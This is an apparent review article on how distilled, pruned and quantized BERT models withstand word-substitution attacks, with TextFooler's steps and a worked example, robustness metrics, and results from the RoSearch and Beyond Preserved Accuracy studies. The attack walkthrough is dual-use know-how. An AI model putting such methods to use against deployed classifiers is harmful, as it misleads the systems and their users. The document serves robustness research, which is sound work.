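# Adversarial robustness of distilled, pruned and quantized language models

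## How models are compressed and how attacks measure their robustness

Model compression means making a trained neural network smaller or faster while keeping most of its accuracy. Engineers compress language models so the models can run on a phone or serve many users at less cost. They can train a smaller model to imitate the original (distillation), delete some of the original model's weights (pruning), or store its numbers with fewer bits (quantization).

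Researchers usually check a compressed model by its accuracy on ordinary test data, from the same source as the training data. By this measure, a good compression method loses a few percentage points or less. But two models that each classify 90% of a test set correctly can disagree on as much as 20% of it, if their errors fall on different items. Accuracy on ordinary text also doesn't measure whether a compressed model withstands altered text as well as the original does. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, complained that evaluations of compressed models often left out robustness, and called the omission a possible safety risk. Researchers have since examined the robustness of quantized models that write program code, for instance in *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025).

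*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) separates general robustness, which is resilience to natural variation and noise, from adversarial robustness, which is resilience to changes made deliberately to cause an error. A model can have one without the other, and the tests for the two are quite different.

### BERT and fine-tuning

Most of the experiments start from BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). It is trained in two stages. In pretraining, the developers hide 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of books and Wikipedia text, and the model learns to predict them from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, they add a small output layer for a particular task, such as telling positive from negative reviews, and adjust all the weights on labelled examples. Fine-tuning takes an hour or less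 on a single Google TPU chip for any result in the original paper. BERT-base, the version that most compression studies use, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

A fine-tuned BERT scores every possible label and converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation trains the student model to copy these probabilities, and most attacks use them as a guide.

### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its standard form. Write $z_i$ for a model's score for label $i$. The probability of that label is

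$$p_i(T)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is 1 in normal use. Take a teacher that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and suppose it gives the labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" the scores 6, 3 and 0 (invented numbers). At $T=1$ the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At $T=3$ they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order is the same, but at the higher temperature the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers carries enough weight for a student to learn from it. The student then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

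$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(T),\,p^{\text{student}}(T)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,p^{\text{student}}(1)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed first distribution is smallest when the second equals it, and $y$ is the correct label. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on the first term. Without the factor $T^2$, the gradient of the first term with respect to a student's score $z_i$ would be roughly $(z_i-v_i)/(NT^2)$ at high temperatures, where $v_i$ is the teacher's score and $N$ is the number of labels, so raising the temperature would make the teacher's influence on training negligible. At high temperatures, distillation is therefore close to matching the raw scores directly.

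This loss constrains the student only on the texts used for distillation, so whether the student also matches the teacher on other inputs has to be tested. One experiment in the 2015 paper suggests that it can. The researchers trained a student on handwritten digits with every 3 removed, and after they corrected a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Adversarial examples are a harder kind of unseen input, though, because a search selects them for making some model fail.

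*A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that train a student model to match its teacher's outputs from methods that train it to match the activations of the teacher's intermediate layers. The three best-known students of BERT-base combine the two approaches in different ways.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | What the student takes from BERT-base |
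|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 110 million | (teacher) |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 66 million | output probabilities, direction of hidden states, initial weights |
| TinyBERT | 4 or 6 | 14.5 or 67 million | embeddings, hidden states and attention in several layers; outputs in the task-specific stage |
| MiniLM | 6 | 66 million | attention patterns and value relations of the last layer |

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, initialize the student with every second layer of the teacher and distil during pretraining, so that users can fine-tune the result on any task as they would BERT. Their loss combines the teacher's probabilities, the masked-word objective and a term that aligns the hidden states of the two models. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. Starting from random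 weights instead lowered the average by 3.69 points, more than removing any single part of the loss. The largest drop from removing one part was 2.96 points, for the teacher's probabilities. DistilBERT has half of BERT-base's layers but more than half of its parameters, because the table of word embeddings stays at full size.

TinyBERT (Jiao, Yin et al., 2019) copies much more of the teacher's internals. The student learns to match the teacher's embeddings, hidden states and attention scores (the numbers that set how strongly each token draws on every other token), first on general text and then on the target task, where it also learns the teacher's outputs. To enlarge the task data, Jiao and colleagues make 20 altered copies of each example, in which each word has a 40% chance of being replaced by one of 15 candidates drawn from BERT or a set of word vectors. These random replacements resemble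 the ones that word-substitution attacks make at test time, but they are not chosen to cause errors. A study that only fine-tunes the general-purpose TinyBERT skips this second stage, so two models called TinyBERT can have been trained quite differently.

*MiniLM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) trains the student only on the attention patterns of the teacher's last layer and the similarities between the "value" vectors that the layer combines, so the student can have any number of layers. Across eight tasks, Wang and colleagues measured an average score of 81.5 for BERT-base and, among six-layer students, 80.4 for MiniLM, 79.1 for the general-purpose TinyBERT and 75.2 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT is further behind BERT-base here than the 97% figure suggests, though the set of tasks is somewhat different. Students of practically the same size can therefore differ by five points on clean data,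 and a comparison of their robustness has to allow for that.

### Pruning

Pruning keeps the architecture and sets some of the weights to zero. *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (2022) writes the resulting subnetwork as $f(x;\,M\odot\theta)$: the weights $\theta$ multiplied, entry by entry, by a mask $M$ of zeros and ones. In magnitude pruning the mask depends only on the size of each weight,

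$$M_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\theta_i|>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set so that the wanted share of weights falls below it. For the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.02 and −0.6 and a target sparsity of 50%, the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1. The pruning can happen in one step or iteratively, with a round of retraining after every cut. *A Win-win Deal* (2022) also describes mask training, which freezes the weights and learns the mask itself by gradient descent. Other methods remove whole attention heads or layers.

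Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, pruned BERT-base by magnitude and continued its pretraining before fine-tuning it on five tasks. Pruning the first 30 to 40% of the weights did not reduce accuracy, but pruning more did. To test whether the loss came from reduced capacity or lost pretraining knowledge, they also set the same weights to zero but let them grow back during fine-tuning, which restores only the capacity. Between 40 and 60% sparsity, the two versions lost about the same amount of accuracy, so the damage came mainly from lost pretraining knowledge. From 70% upwards, the regrown models recovered part of the loss, so the smaller number of weights also mattered. These results concern clean accuracy, but a similar control would be useful in robustness studies.

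A model with 50% sparsity does not necessarily run twice as fast, because its matrices keep their shape and graphics processors cannot easily skip scattered zeros.

### Quantization

Quantization keeps every weight and stores it more coarsely. BERT's weights are normally 32-bit floating-point numbers, whereas an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, link the two with

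$$r=S(q-Z)$$

where $q$ is the stored integer and $r$ the real number it stands for. The scale $S$ is the distance between neighbouring representable numbers, and the zero point $Z$ is the integer that stands for exactly 0. For numbers between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ and $b$ bits, *iRNN* (2021) spells out the conversion:

$$S=\frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{2^b-1},\qquad Z=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{-x_{\min}}{S}\right),\qquad q=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{S}\right)+Z$$

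Suppose the weights of a matrix run from −1 to 1.55. Then $S=0.01$ and $Z=100$, and a weight of 0.237 becomes the integer 124, which converts back to 0.24. The rounding error is at most half the scale, as *Training Integer-Only Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) notes, so here it is at most 0.005. A single outlier can make the error much larger. If one weight were 24.5, the scale would grow to 0.1 and the weight of 0.237 would come back as 0.2. Jacob and colleagues list such outliers among the common reasons why simple rounding fails.

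*Q8BERT* (Zafrir, Boudoukh and colleagues, 2019) quantized BERT to 8 bits with a symmetric scheme, which maps the largest absolute weight to an end of the range −127 to 127 and needs no zero point. Rounding the embeddings and fully connected layers, which hold over 99% of the weights, made the model about four times smaller. The paper compared post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model, with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during fine-tuning while updating a full-precision copy of the weights. In post-training quantization, the software computed the scale for the activations separately for each input. In quantization-aware training, the procedure treated rounding as the identity when computing gradients, because rounding has no useful gradient. Post-training quantization lowered scores by 1.4 to 9.5% of the original, depending on the task, while quantization-aware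 training lowered them by at most 1.4%.

Distillation usually changes a network's depth, pruning changes the number of nonzero weights, and quantization changes their precision. The methods also differ in how much new training they involve. A distilled student goes through a second training process with a new objective, and a pruned model has usually had some retraining, so a change in robustness could come from either the size or the training. Post-training quantization avoids this ambiguity best because it alters the weights without training, but it does not reduce the number of parameters.

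### How a word-substitution attack works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack used most often in studies of compressed BERT models. It assumes the attacker cannot inspect the model's weights but can submit any text and see the predicted label and the probabilities.

1. Delete each word of the text in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in the probability of the new label. Rank the words by this importance score, and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
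2. For the top-ranked word, fetch up to 50 synonyms: the words whose vectors lie closest to its own, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, in a set of word vectors tuned for synonymy.
3. Discard synonyms with a different part of speech. Put each remaining one into the sentence, and discard it if the new sentence drifts too far from the old one according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into comparable vectors.
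4. Query the model with every surviving version. If one or more of them change the label, take the one most similar to the original sentence and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and go on to the next word in the ranking. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

In this invented example, a sentiment classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.91 probability of being positive. Removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.38 and flips the label, so the word's importance is (0.91 − 0.38) + (0.62 − 0.09) = 1.06. The scores for "acting", "plot" and "thin" are 0.06, 0.01 and −0.06. The attack therefore starts with "superb". Among the candidate replacements, "superbly" fails the part-of-speech check and "palatial" fails the similarity check. The other three, "excellent", "terrific" and "grand", lower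 the probability to 0.90, 0.82 and 0.61. None flips the label, so the attack keeps "grand", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "acting". Replacing "acting" with "performing" gives 0.55, and replacing it with "playing" gives 0.44, which makes the label negative. The search stops with "The plot is thin but the playing is grand", which a person would still read as praise for the cast.

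TextFooler uses a greedy search that processes each word once, without revisiting earlier substitutions. When it fails, another combination of synonyms may still change the model's prediction, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the model's robustness to synonym changes in general.

In 2019 tests on 1,000 items per dataset, Jin and colleagues cut BERT-base's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. They cut its accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first. Much of the attack's effect came from how it ranked words for replacement. When they replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on a set of short film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

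Some of these attacks succeed because they change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts, and the two labels agreed for 92% of the short reviews (altered to fool a smaller recurrent network) and 85% of the SNLI pairs. Entailment is the more delicate task because replacing a word with a near-synonym can change the right answer. For example, "a kid with red hat is running" entails that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. A model that changes its answer when "kid" is replaced with "girl" is correct, but the metric counts it as fooled. Differences of a point or two between models on entailment data therefore deserve some suspicion.

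Three other attacks recur in the literature. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *BERT-ATTACK*) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and takes substitutes from a pretrained BERT's predictions at that position so that they fit the context. PWWS (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*) takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. It decides which words to replace first by combining each word's importance with how much its substitute changes the predicted probability. The particle-swarm attack in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) finds substitutes using sememes, the minimal units of meaning into which the HowNet dictionary breaks words down. Instead of a greedy search, it uses a population of altered sentences that move towards the best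 ones found so far. The software library TextAttack includes ready-made versions of these attacks, which makes results from different groups easier to compare.

### What the metrics count

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items and a model classifies 900 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. The attack leaves the other 100 alone, since they are wrong already, and manages to flip 830 of the 900. Seventy items remain correct. After-attack accuracy is 70 out of 1,000, or 7.0%, and the attack success rate is 830 out of 900, or 92.2%. With $A$ for the two accuracies and $s$ for the success rate,

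$$A_{\text{after}}=A_{\text{clean}}\,(1-s)$$

Jin and colleagues' figures fit this definition. They report a 99.7% success rate for an attack that cut a recurrent network's accuracy on film reviews from 89.8% to 0.3%.

Compressed models nearly always start with somewhat lower clean accuracy, so by this formula, after-attack accuracy on its own tends to make them look more fragile than they are. Suppose a compressed model has a clean accuracy of 80%, and the attack succeeds on 92.2% of the items the model gets right, the same rate as for the original. Its after-attack accuracy is then 6.2%, against 7.0% for the original. The difference grows as attacks get weaker. At a success rate of 50% for both models, the same ten-point gap in clean accuracy leaves the compressed model at 40% and the original at 45%. Comparing success rates instead removes this effect, but not perfectly, because the two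 models are then attacked on different sets of items, and the items that only the more accurate model gets right may well be the ones where it is least sure.

Small differences in after-attack accuracy can also be due to chance. For an accuracy of 7.0% on 1,000 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.07\times0.93/1000}$, or about 0.8 percentage points, so a single run on a sample of this size can't reliably distinguish 7.0% from 6.2%.

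Query counts help distinguish models when their after-attack accuracies are all close to zero. The attack on the invented review above took 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions, three for "superb" and two for "acting". If the model had still predicted "positive" after "playing" replaced "acting", the attack would have moved on to "plot" and perhaps succeeded there. After-attack accuracy would then have been the same, but the query count would have been higher. Query counts also depend heavily on the length of the text. Against BERT-base, TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries for film reviews of about 215 words and 60 for SNLI hypotheses of about 8 words. Query counts are therefore comparable only between models that face the same attack on the same data.

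### Four designs for a robustness test

The same metric can mean different things depending on where the altered texts come from. In a direct attack, the researcher runs a new search against every model, so that each is tested on the examples that work best against it. Xu and colleagues did this for each of their compressed models. This design matches what a real attacker with access to the deployed model could do. But the search depends on the model's own probabilities. If compression makes those probabilities a worse guide, for instance because rounding erases small differences, the attack may fail even though altered texts that fool the model are no rarer than before.

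A transferred attack tests one model with adversarial examples found against another, which takes much less computation than attacking each model directly. *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues, 2024) describes generating adversarial examples and then feeding them to both the original and the quantized models. This kind of comparison is biased against the model used to find the examples. That model gets every successful example wrong by construction, so no other model can do worse on them. In Jin and colleagues' results on film reviews, transferred examples rank a small convolutional network far above BERT, but direct attacks rank it below. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the examples that had fooled BERT, while under direct attack its accuracy was 0.0%, compared with 13.6% for BERT.

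Some benchmarks, such as AdvGLUE, pool adversarial examples found against several models into one test set and use it for every model. This spreads the disadvantage across the contributing models but doesn't remove it. If three models each supply a third of the set, and any model gets 60% of the examples made against another model right, each contributor scores 40% because it fails on its own third, while an equally robust outside model scores 60%. A distilled student that supplied no examples may still be at a disadvantage, because it may resemble a contributing teacher closely enough to share its errors. Readers need to know which models supplied the examples to interpret the scores.

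A fixed out-of-distribution test set consists of sentences, written by people or generated from templates, that differ systematically from the training data, typically so that a shortcut fails. In entailment data, for example, a second sentence that repeats the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can score well by checking the overlap. "The lawyer advised the doctor" contains the same words as "The doctor advised the lawyer" but does not follow from it. Every model is tested on the same items, and none was the target of a search to find them, so the comparison between a compressed model and its original is fairer than one based on a transferred attack. However, the test set measures reliance only on the shortcut its designers had in mind. A model can answer every word-overlap item correctly and still classify a film review differently when "superb" is replaced with "grand".

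## Distilled sentiment classifiers attacked with TextFooler

In *RoSearch*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) attacked two distilled students of BERT-base, both directly and with transferred adversarial examples, using TextFooler throughout. They then looked for ways to make such students more robust. Their main task was SST-2, the GLUE task of labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

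One student was PKD, short for patient knowledge distillation, which Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Patient Knowledge Distillation for BERT Model Compression*. It has six layers and 67 million parameters, and its training starts from the first six layers of the pretrained BERT. To the standard distillation loss, Sun and colleagues add a term that pulls the student's hidden states towards those of every second layer of the teacher:

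$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left\lVert\frac{h_j^{\text{student}}}{\lVert h_j^{\text{student}}\rVert}-\frac{h_{2j}^{\text{teacher}}}{\lVert h_{2j}^{\text{teacher}}\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}$ is the standard loss, and $h_j$ is the layer-$j$ hidden state of the marker token at the start of the text, which BERT uses to classify the text.

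The other student, AdaBERT, is a convolutional network. It computes the output at each position from a few neighbouring words, whereas BERT's attention draws on the whole sentence. *AdaBERT* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) used an automated search to select a small architecture for each task. The one selected for SST-2 has three layers and 6.4 million parameters in total, a seventeenth as many as BERT-base. Guo and colleagues repeated the distillation with this architecture and reached 89.0% clean accuracy, compared with the 91.8% Chen and colleagues had reported.

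### Direct attacks

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 92.3% | 12.4% | 86.6% | 19.3% | 169 |
| PKD | 67 million | 90.7% | 6.2% | 93.2% | 14.7% | 121 |
| AdaBERT | 6.4 million | 89.0% | 7.1% | 92.0% | 14.0% | 113 |

The success rates are calculated from the clean and after-attack accuracies. Both students' after-attack accuracy is only about half of BERT's, and their lower clean accuracy explains almost none of this gap. If the attack had succeeded as often against them as against BERT, PKD would have kept 12.2% accuracy and AdaBERT 12.0%. With 1,000 attacked reviews, the standard error of each after-attack figure would be about one point, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between teacher and students, though it could easily account for the 0.9-point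 difference between the students. PKD was also less robust than BERT on AG News, a set of news items in four topics. Its clean accuracy nearly matched BERT's (94.8% against 95.0%), but its after-attack accuracy was only 18.7%, compared with 27.0% for BERT.

Because every model's after-attack accuracy is this close to zero, the last two columns are a better measure of how hard each one was to fool. After-attack accuracy is the same whether the attack needed one synonym or six. In a sentence of 20 words, TextFooler had to change about four words to fool BERT and just under three to fool either student. The query counts differ proportionally more after subtracting the 21 queries that the attack makes on such a sentence before it tries any synonym (one for the original and 20 for the deletions). That leaves about 148 queries for trying synonyms on BERT, 100 on PKD and 92 on AdaBERT.

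Other experiments support using the number of changed words to measure robustness. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), changes of one to three words fooled a small recurrent network most often, then BERT, then RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining. Among examples that needed four or more changes, the order reversed. Query counts are harder to interpret because a failed search runs through every word. If the averages include failures, BERT's higher count is partly a result of its higher after-attack accuracy, not separate evidence of robustness.

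### Transferred attacks

When Guo and colleagues transferred attacks between models, AdaBERT correctly classified 53.7% of the examples that had fooled BERT, and PKD correctly classified 56.4%. PKD correctly classified 61.0% of the examples made against AdaBERT, and AdaBERT 56.5% of those made against PKD.

More than half of the adversarial examples fool only the model they were made for. The rest are still a practical risk because an attacker can use them without querying the target model. TextFooler finds an example that fools BERT for about 80 of every 100 reviews, and about 37 of those 80 also fool AdaBERT. Attacking AdaBERT directly flips its prediction on 82 of every 100 reviews.

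There is little sign here that a student picks up BERT's weak points by learning to copy it. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured transfer among 63 models. On AG News, about 40 to 45% of the examples found against one model also fooled others of the same broad architecture, which is similar to the students' error rates of 44 and 46% on BERT's examples. Jin and colleagues gave BERT's adversarial SNLI pairs to two entailment networks that had no connection with BERT, and these got 45.4% and 41.8% wrong, again close to the students' rates. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough. Yuan and colleagues also found that the way a model splits text into units affects transfer most and its depth least. Both students split text into word pieces as BERT does, which might account for some of the transfer.

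### A robust teacher and adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning adds adversarial versions of the training texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. It raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 12.4% to 21.3% and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Jin and colleagues had found a similar gain, from 11.5% to 18.7%, on another set of short film reviews.

Guo and colleagues then distilled AdaBERT again with this more robust BERT as its teacher.

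| Distillation data | Ordinary teacher: clean / after attack | Adversarially trained teacher: clean / after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 89.0% / 7.1% | 87.5% / 7.3% |
| Adversarial examples added | 87.3% / 7.6% | 86.5% / 7.9% |

The teacher gained 8.9 points, but the student gained at most 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. One plausible reason is that the two teachers give similar probabilities on unaltered reviews, so the student can learn little about how they differ. The added adversarial examples should have helped, but they came from fine-tuning BERT, and examples that fool BERT often fail to fool AdaBERT.

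Robustness can pass from teacher to student in image classification, though not reliably. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) used only clean images to distill an adversarially trained network with 44.5% accuracy under attack into a smaller one, which kept 38.2%. But when they started from a larger teacher with 45.8%, the same kind of student kept only 5.5%. Their own method alters each training image to fool the student, then trains the student to match the teacher's answer for the unaltered image. With the 44.5% teacher, it produced a student with 50.2% accuracy under attack. Guo and colleagues did not try this with text, so their result shows that a simpler procedure failed on one very small student. MATE-KD, which generates adversarial text during distillation, outscored its BERT teacher on the adversarial test set in *How to Select One Among All?*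 (2021).

Later work on images has examined why some robust teachers fail. A common explanation, as *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) notes, is the difference in capacity between teacher and student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, propose a more specific mechanism. They identified training images that no model of a given architecture learned to classify robustly across 60 training runs, nearly 9,000 for a small network and about 1,560 for the largest. For a simplified two-layer student, they proved that a teacher that is confident about such images causes the student to memorise noise, while an uncertain teacher does not. The proof covers students that train on adversarial inputs, so it doesn't directly explain why AdaBERT gained nothing from clean reviews.

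The other repair was to fine-tune the students themselves on adversarial examples after distillation.

| Model | Clean accuracy before and after | After-attack accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92.3% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 21.3% |
| PKD | 90.7% → 83.7% | 6.2% → 14.0% |
| AdaBERT | 89.0% → 73.4% | 7.1% → 22.0% |

AdaBERT caught up with BERT under attack, but it now misclassified more than a quarter of ordinary reviews. Both students lost roughly one point of clean accuracy for every point they gained under attack. On AG News, PKD lost 4.8 points of clean accuracy and gained only 0.6 under attack. These figures depend on the strength of the adversarial training, which the developer can adjust. Guo and colleagues also trained only on the correct labels at this stage, without the teacher's probabilities. That probably matters little for PKD, since Sun and colleagues got 90.7%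 on SST-2 from a six-layer BERT trained without a teacher, against 92.0% for PKD.

### Limited capacity and other explanations

Guo and colleagues suggest three reasons why the students are more fragile than BERT: they have less capacity, they learned from a teacher that was not robust itself, and nobody designed them to resist attacks. Of these, only lower capacity could explain the difference, and Guo and colleagues support it by citing earlier work on images. Learning from a fragile teacher explains why a student is no more robust than its teacher, but not why it is less robust. BERT had no defence either, so the third reason cannot explain a difference between them.

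The paper's results are mixed on whether parameter count determines robustness. The accuracy lost to adversarial fine-tuning does rise as the models get smaller, from 0.2 points for BERT to 7.0 for PKD and 15.6 for AdaBERT. In the direct attacks, however, PKD is no more robust than AdaBERT by after-attack accuracy and only marginally harder to fool by the other two measures, although it has ten times as many parameters. If parameter count determined robustness, PKD should fall somewhere between AdaBERT and BERT.

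AdaBERT is a poor test of capacity because it also differs from BERT in other ways: it uses convolutions instead of attention, has shorter word vectors, and does not start from BERT's pretrained layers. It also behaves much like small classifiers trained without a teacher, which can have low robustness too. On short film reviews, Jin and colleagues' convolutional network kept 2.8% accuracy after an average of 123 queries and their recurrent network 3.1% after 126, while BERT kept 11.5% after 166.

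PKD is the more informative case because it keeps BERT's architecture and half of its pretrained layers, but it too differs from its teacher in both size and training. Attacking the six-layer BERT that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned without a teacher would have separated the effects of size and training, but Guo and colleagues did not include such a model. Xu and colleagues attacked PKD on entailment data, alongside other compressed models.

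### Searching for a more robust architecture

Since neither repair worked well, Guo and colleagues turned to the shape of the student. Their search program, RoSearch, builds each student from a block of up to four layers and repeats the block three to eight times. A layer can be an ordinary convolution, a cheaper "separable" convolution, self-attention or a gated linear unit, which multiplies one transformation of its input by another. The connections can run between any two layers of the block as long as they point forwards. The search is evolutionary:

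1. Take the simplest possible architecture and change it at random in many ways, to get a population of 100.
2. Distil BERT into each architecture.
3. Measure each student's clean accuracy, attack it with TextFooler, count its parameters and combine the three numbers into a fitness score.
4. Draw architectures at random to compete, two at a time. Delete the one with the lower score, and add a slightly altered copy of the one with the higher score.
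5. Distil and score the new architecture, and repeat until the scores stop improving.

With accuracies in percent and $N$ for the number of parameters in millions, the fitness is

$$F=A_{\text{clean}}+A_{\text{after}}-2N$$

so an extra million parameters has to bring two more points of accuracy to be worthwhile.

On SST-2, the student that Guo and colleagues selected has 24 million parameters and keeps 45.8% accuracy under attack, nearly four times as much as BERT. On AG News, a student with 16.9 million parameters keeps 47.8%. Clean accuracy is 84.1% on SST-2 and 90.3% on AG News, which is 8.2 and 4.7 points below BERT. Guo and colleagues call this drop low, but it doubles the errors on ordinary SST-2 reviews. Sun and colleagues got 86.4% clean accuracy on SST-2 from a three-layer BERT without distillation.

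The fitness function does not clearly favour the selected student either. The student scores 84.1 + 45.8 − 48 = 81.9, while plain AdaBERT, with 7.1% accuracy under attack, scores 83.3. Guo and colleagues point out that students with similar scores can differ in accuracy and robustness, so the result depends partly on which student they chose to present.

Among the architectures tried in the search on SST-2, those with more than three connected layers per block were clearly more robust, though robustness fell again beyond eight. Convolutions and gated linear units correlated with higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, while attention layers correlated with lower accuracy and, in moderate numbers, higher robustness. Only separable convolutions, in moderate numbers, correlated with both higher accuracy and higher robustness. These correlations come from one evolving population, where each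 new architecture inherits most of its features from its parent, so they can't show which feature caused the differences.

If the 45.8% reflects real robustness, it is strong evidence that capacity is not the main limit, because this student has about a third of PKD's parameters but seven times its after-attack accuracy. But Guo and colleagues tested the selected students only with TextFooler, the attack that had guided the search. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) tested BERT and a distilled version of it with three attacks. The setup described in RoSearch also mentions no separate data for the search, so the program may have selected students on the same reviews used for their final scores.

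A search of this kind can favor students that disrupt the attack without being more robust. TextFooler relies on small changes in the model's probabilities, and Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that these changes can easily disappear. They divided the scores of a film-review classifier based on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, by a small temperature. Every prediction stayed the same, but average confidence rose from 97.1% to nearly 100%, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. When they ran the attack on a recalibrated copy and tested the overconfident model on the resulting examples, accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

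That illusory gain is about as large as the one RoSearch achieved. Guo and colleagues report neither their selected students' confidence nor an attack on recalibrated probabilities, so overconfidence could account for some or even most of the improvement. A quick partial check would have been to test the students on the adversarial examples already found against BERT, which don't depend on the students' probabilities. In Raina and colleagues' experiments, transferred examples like these revealed part of the illusory gain, but less than recalibration did.

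## Nine compressed versions of BERT attacked on the same task

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu and colleagues compressed BERT-base in nine ways and attacked every version directly with TextFooler. They included a six-layer BERT trained without a teacher, a control missing from the RoSearch study.

The main task was MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference). It has the same three labels as SNLI (entailment, neutral and contradiction), but its sentences come from more varied sources, including transcribed speech, popular fiction and government reports. The test data have a "matched" part, from the same genres as the training data, and a "mismatched" part, from other genres. The clean accuracies below are for the matched part.

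Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI to serve as the teacher. Six of the nine compressed versions start from its weights: the pruned model, the model with post-training quantization, and four six-layer models initialized from the teacher's first six layers. One of these four is PKD, which Sun and colleagues had originally started from pretrained BERT. The other three versions don't use the fine-tuned teacher at all. DistilBERT and TinyBERT had already been distilled from pretrained BERT, and Xu and colleagues only fine-tuned them on MNLI, so this TinyBERT skipped its task-specific distillation stage. The model with quantization-aware training also started from pretrained BERT.

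### Six-layer models with different training

| Model | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | After-attack ÷ clean | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (12 layers) | pretrained BERT | 84.5% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 89.6 |
| Truncation with fine-tuning | teacher's first six layers | 81.1% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 78.0 |
| DistilBERT | general-purpose student | 82.4% | 5.9% | 7.2% | 80.8 |
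| Pure distillation | teacher's first six layers | 81.1% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 80.1 |
| PKD | teacher's first six layers | 81.3% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 81.9 |
| TinyBERT | general-purpose student | 82.7% | 6.7% | 8.1% | 82.1 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | teacher's first six layers | 81.8% | 8.3% | 10.1% | 89.7 |

The fifth column is the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack, or one minus the attack success rate. It shows that the students' lower clean accuracy explains very little of their fragility. If the attack had succeeded only as often against DistilBERT as against the teacher, DistilBERT would have kept 7.9% accuracy. It kept 5.9%, so lower clean accuracy accounts for 0.2 of the 2.2 points between DistilBERT and the teacher. For the truncated model, it accounts for 0.3 of 3.7 points.

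These ratios are approximate because the clean and after-attack accuracies probably come from different data. The clean scores come from the GLUE test server, which keeps the correct labels hidden. TextFooler needs those labels, so Xu and colleagues probably attacked the public development set, where Jin and colleagues had measured similar after-attack accuracies for BERT (9.6% on the matched part and 8.3% on the mismatched part). Mixing the data has little effect on the ratios, since an error of two points in the teacher's clean accuracy would change its ratio by only about 0.2 points.

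The most informative comparison is among the four models that begin as the teacher's first six layers. They have the same architecture, starting weights and number of parameters (66 million), and they are trained on the same MNLI texts. Their after-attack accuracy still ranges from 4.4% to 8.3%, so parameter count can't fully explain the differences in robustness. Some minor settings also differ, such as the batch size, which is 128 for truncation and 64 for the two distilled models.

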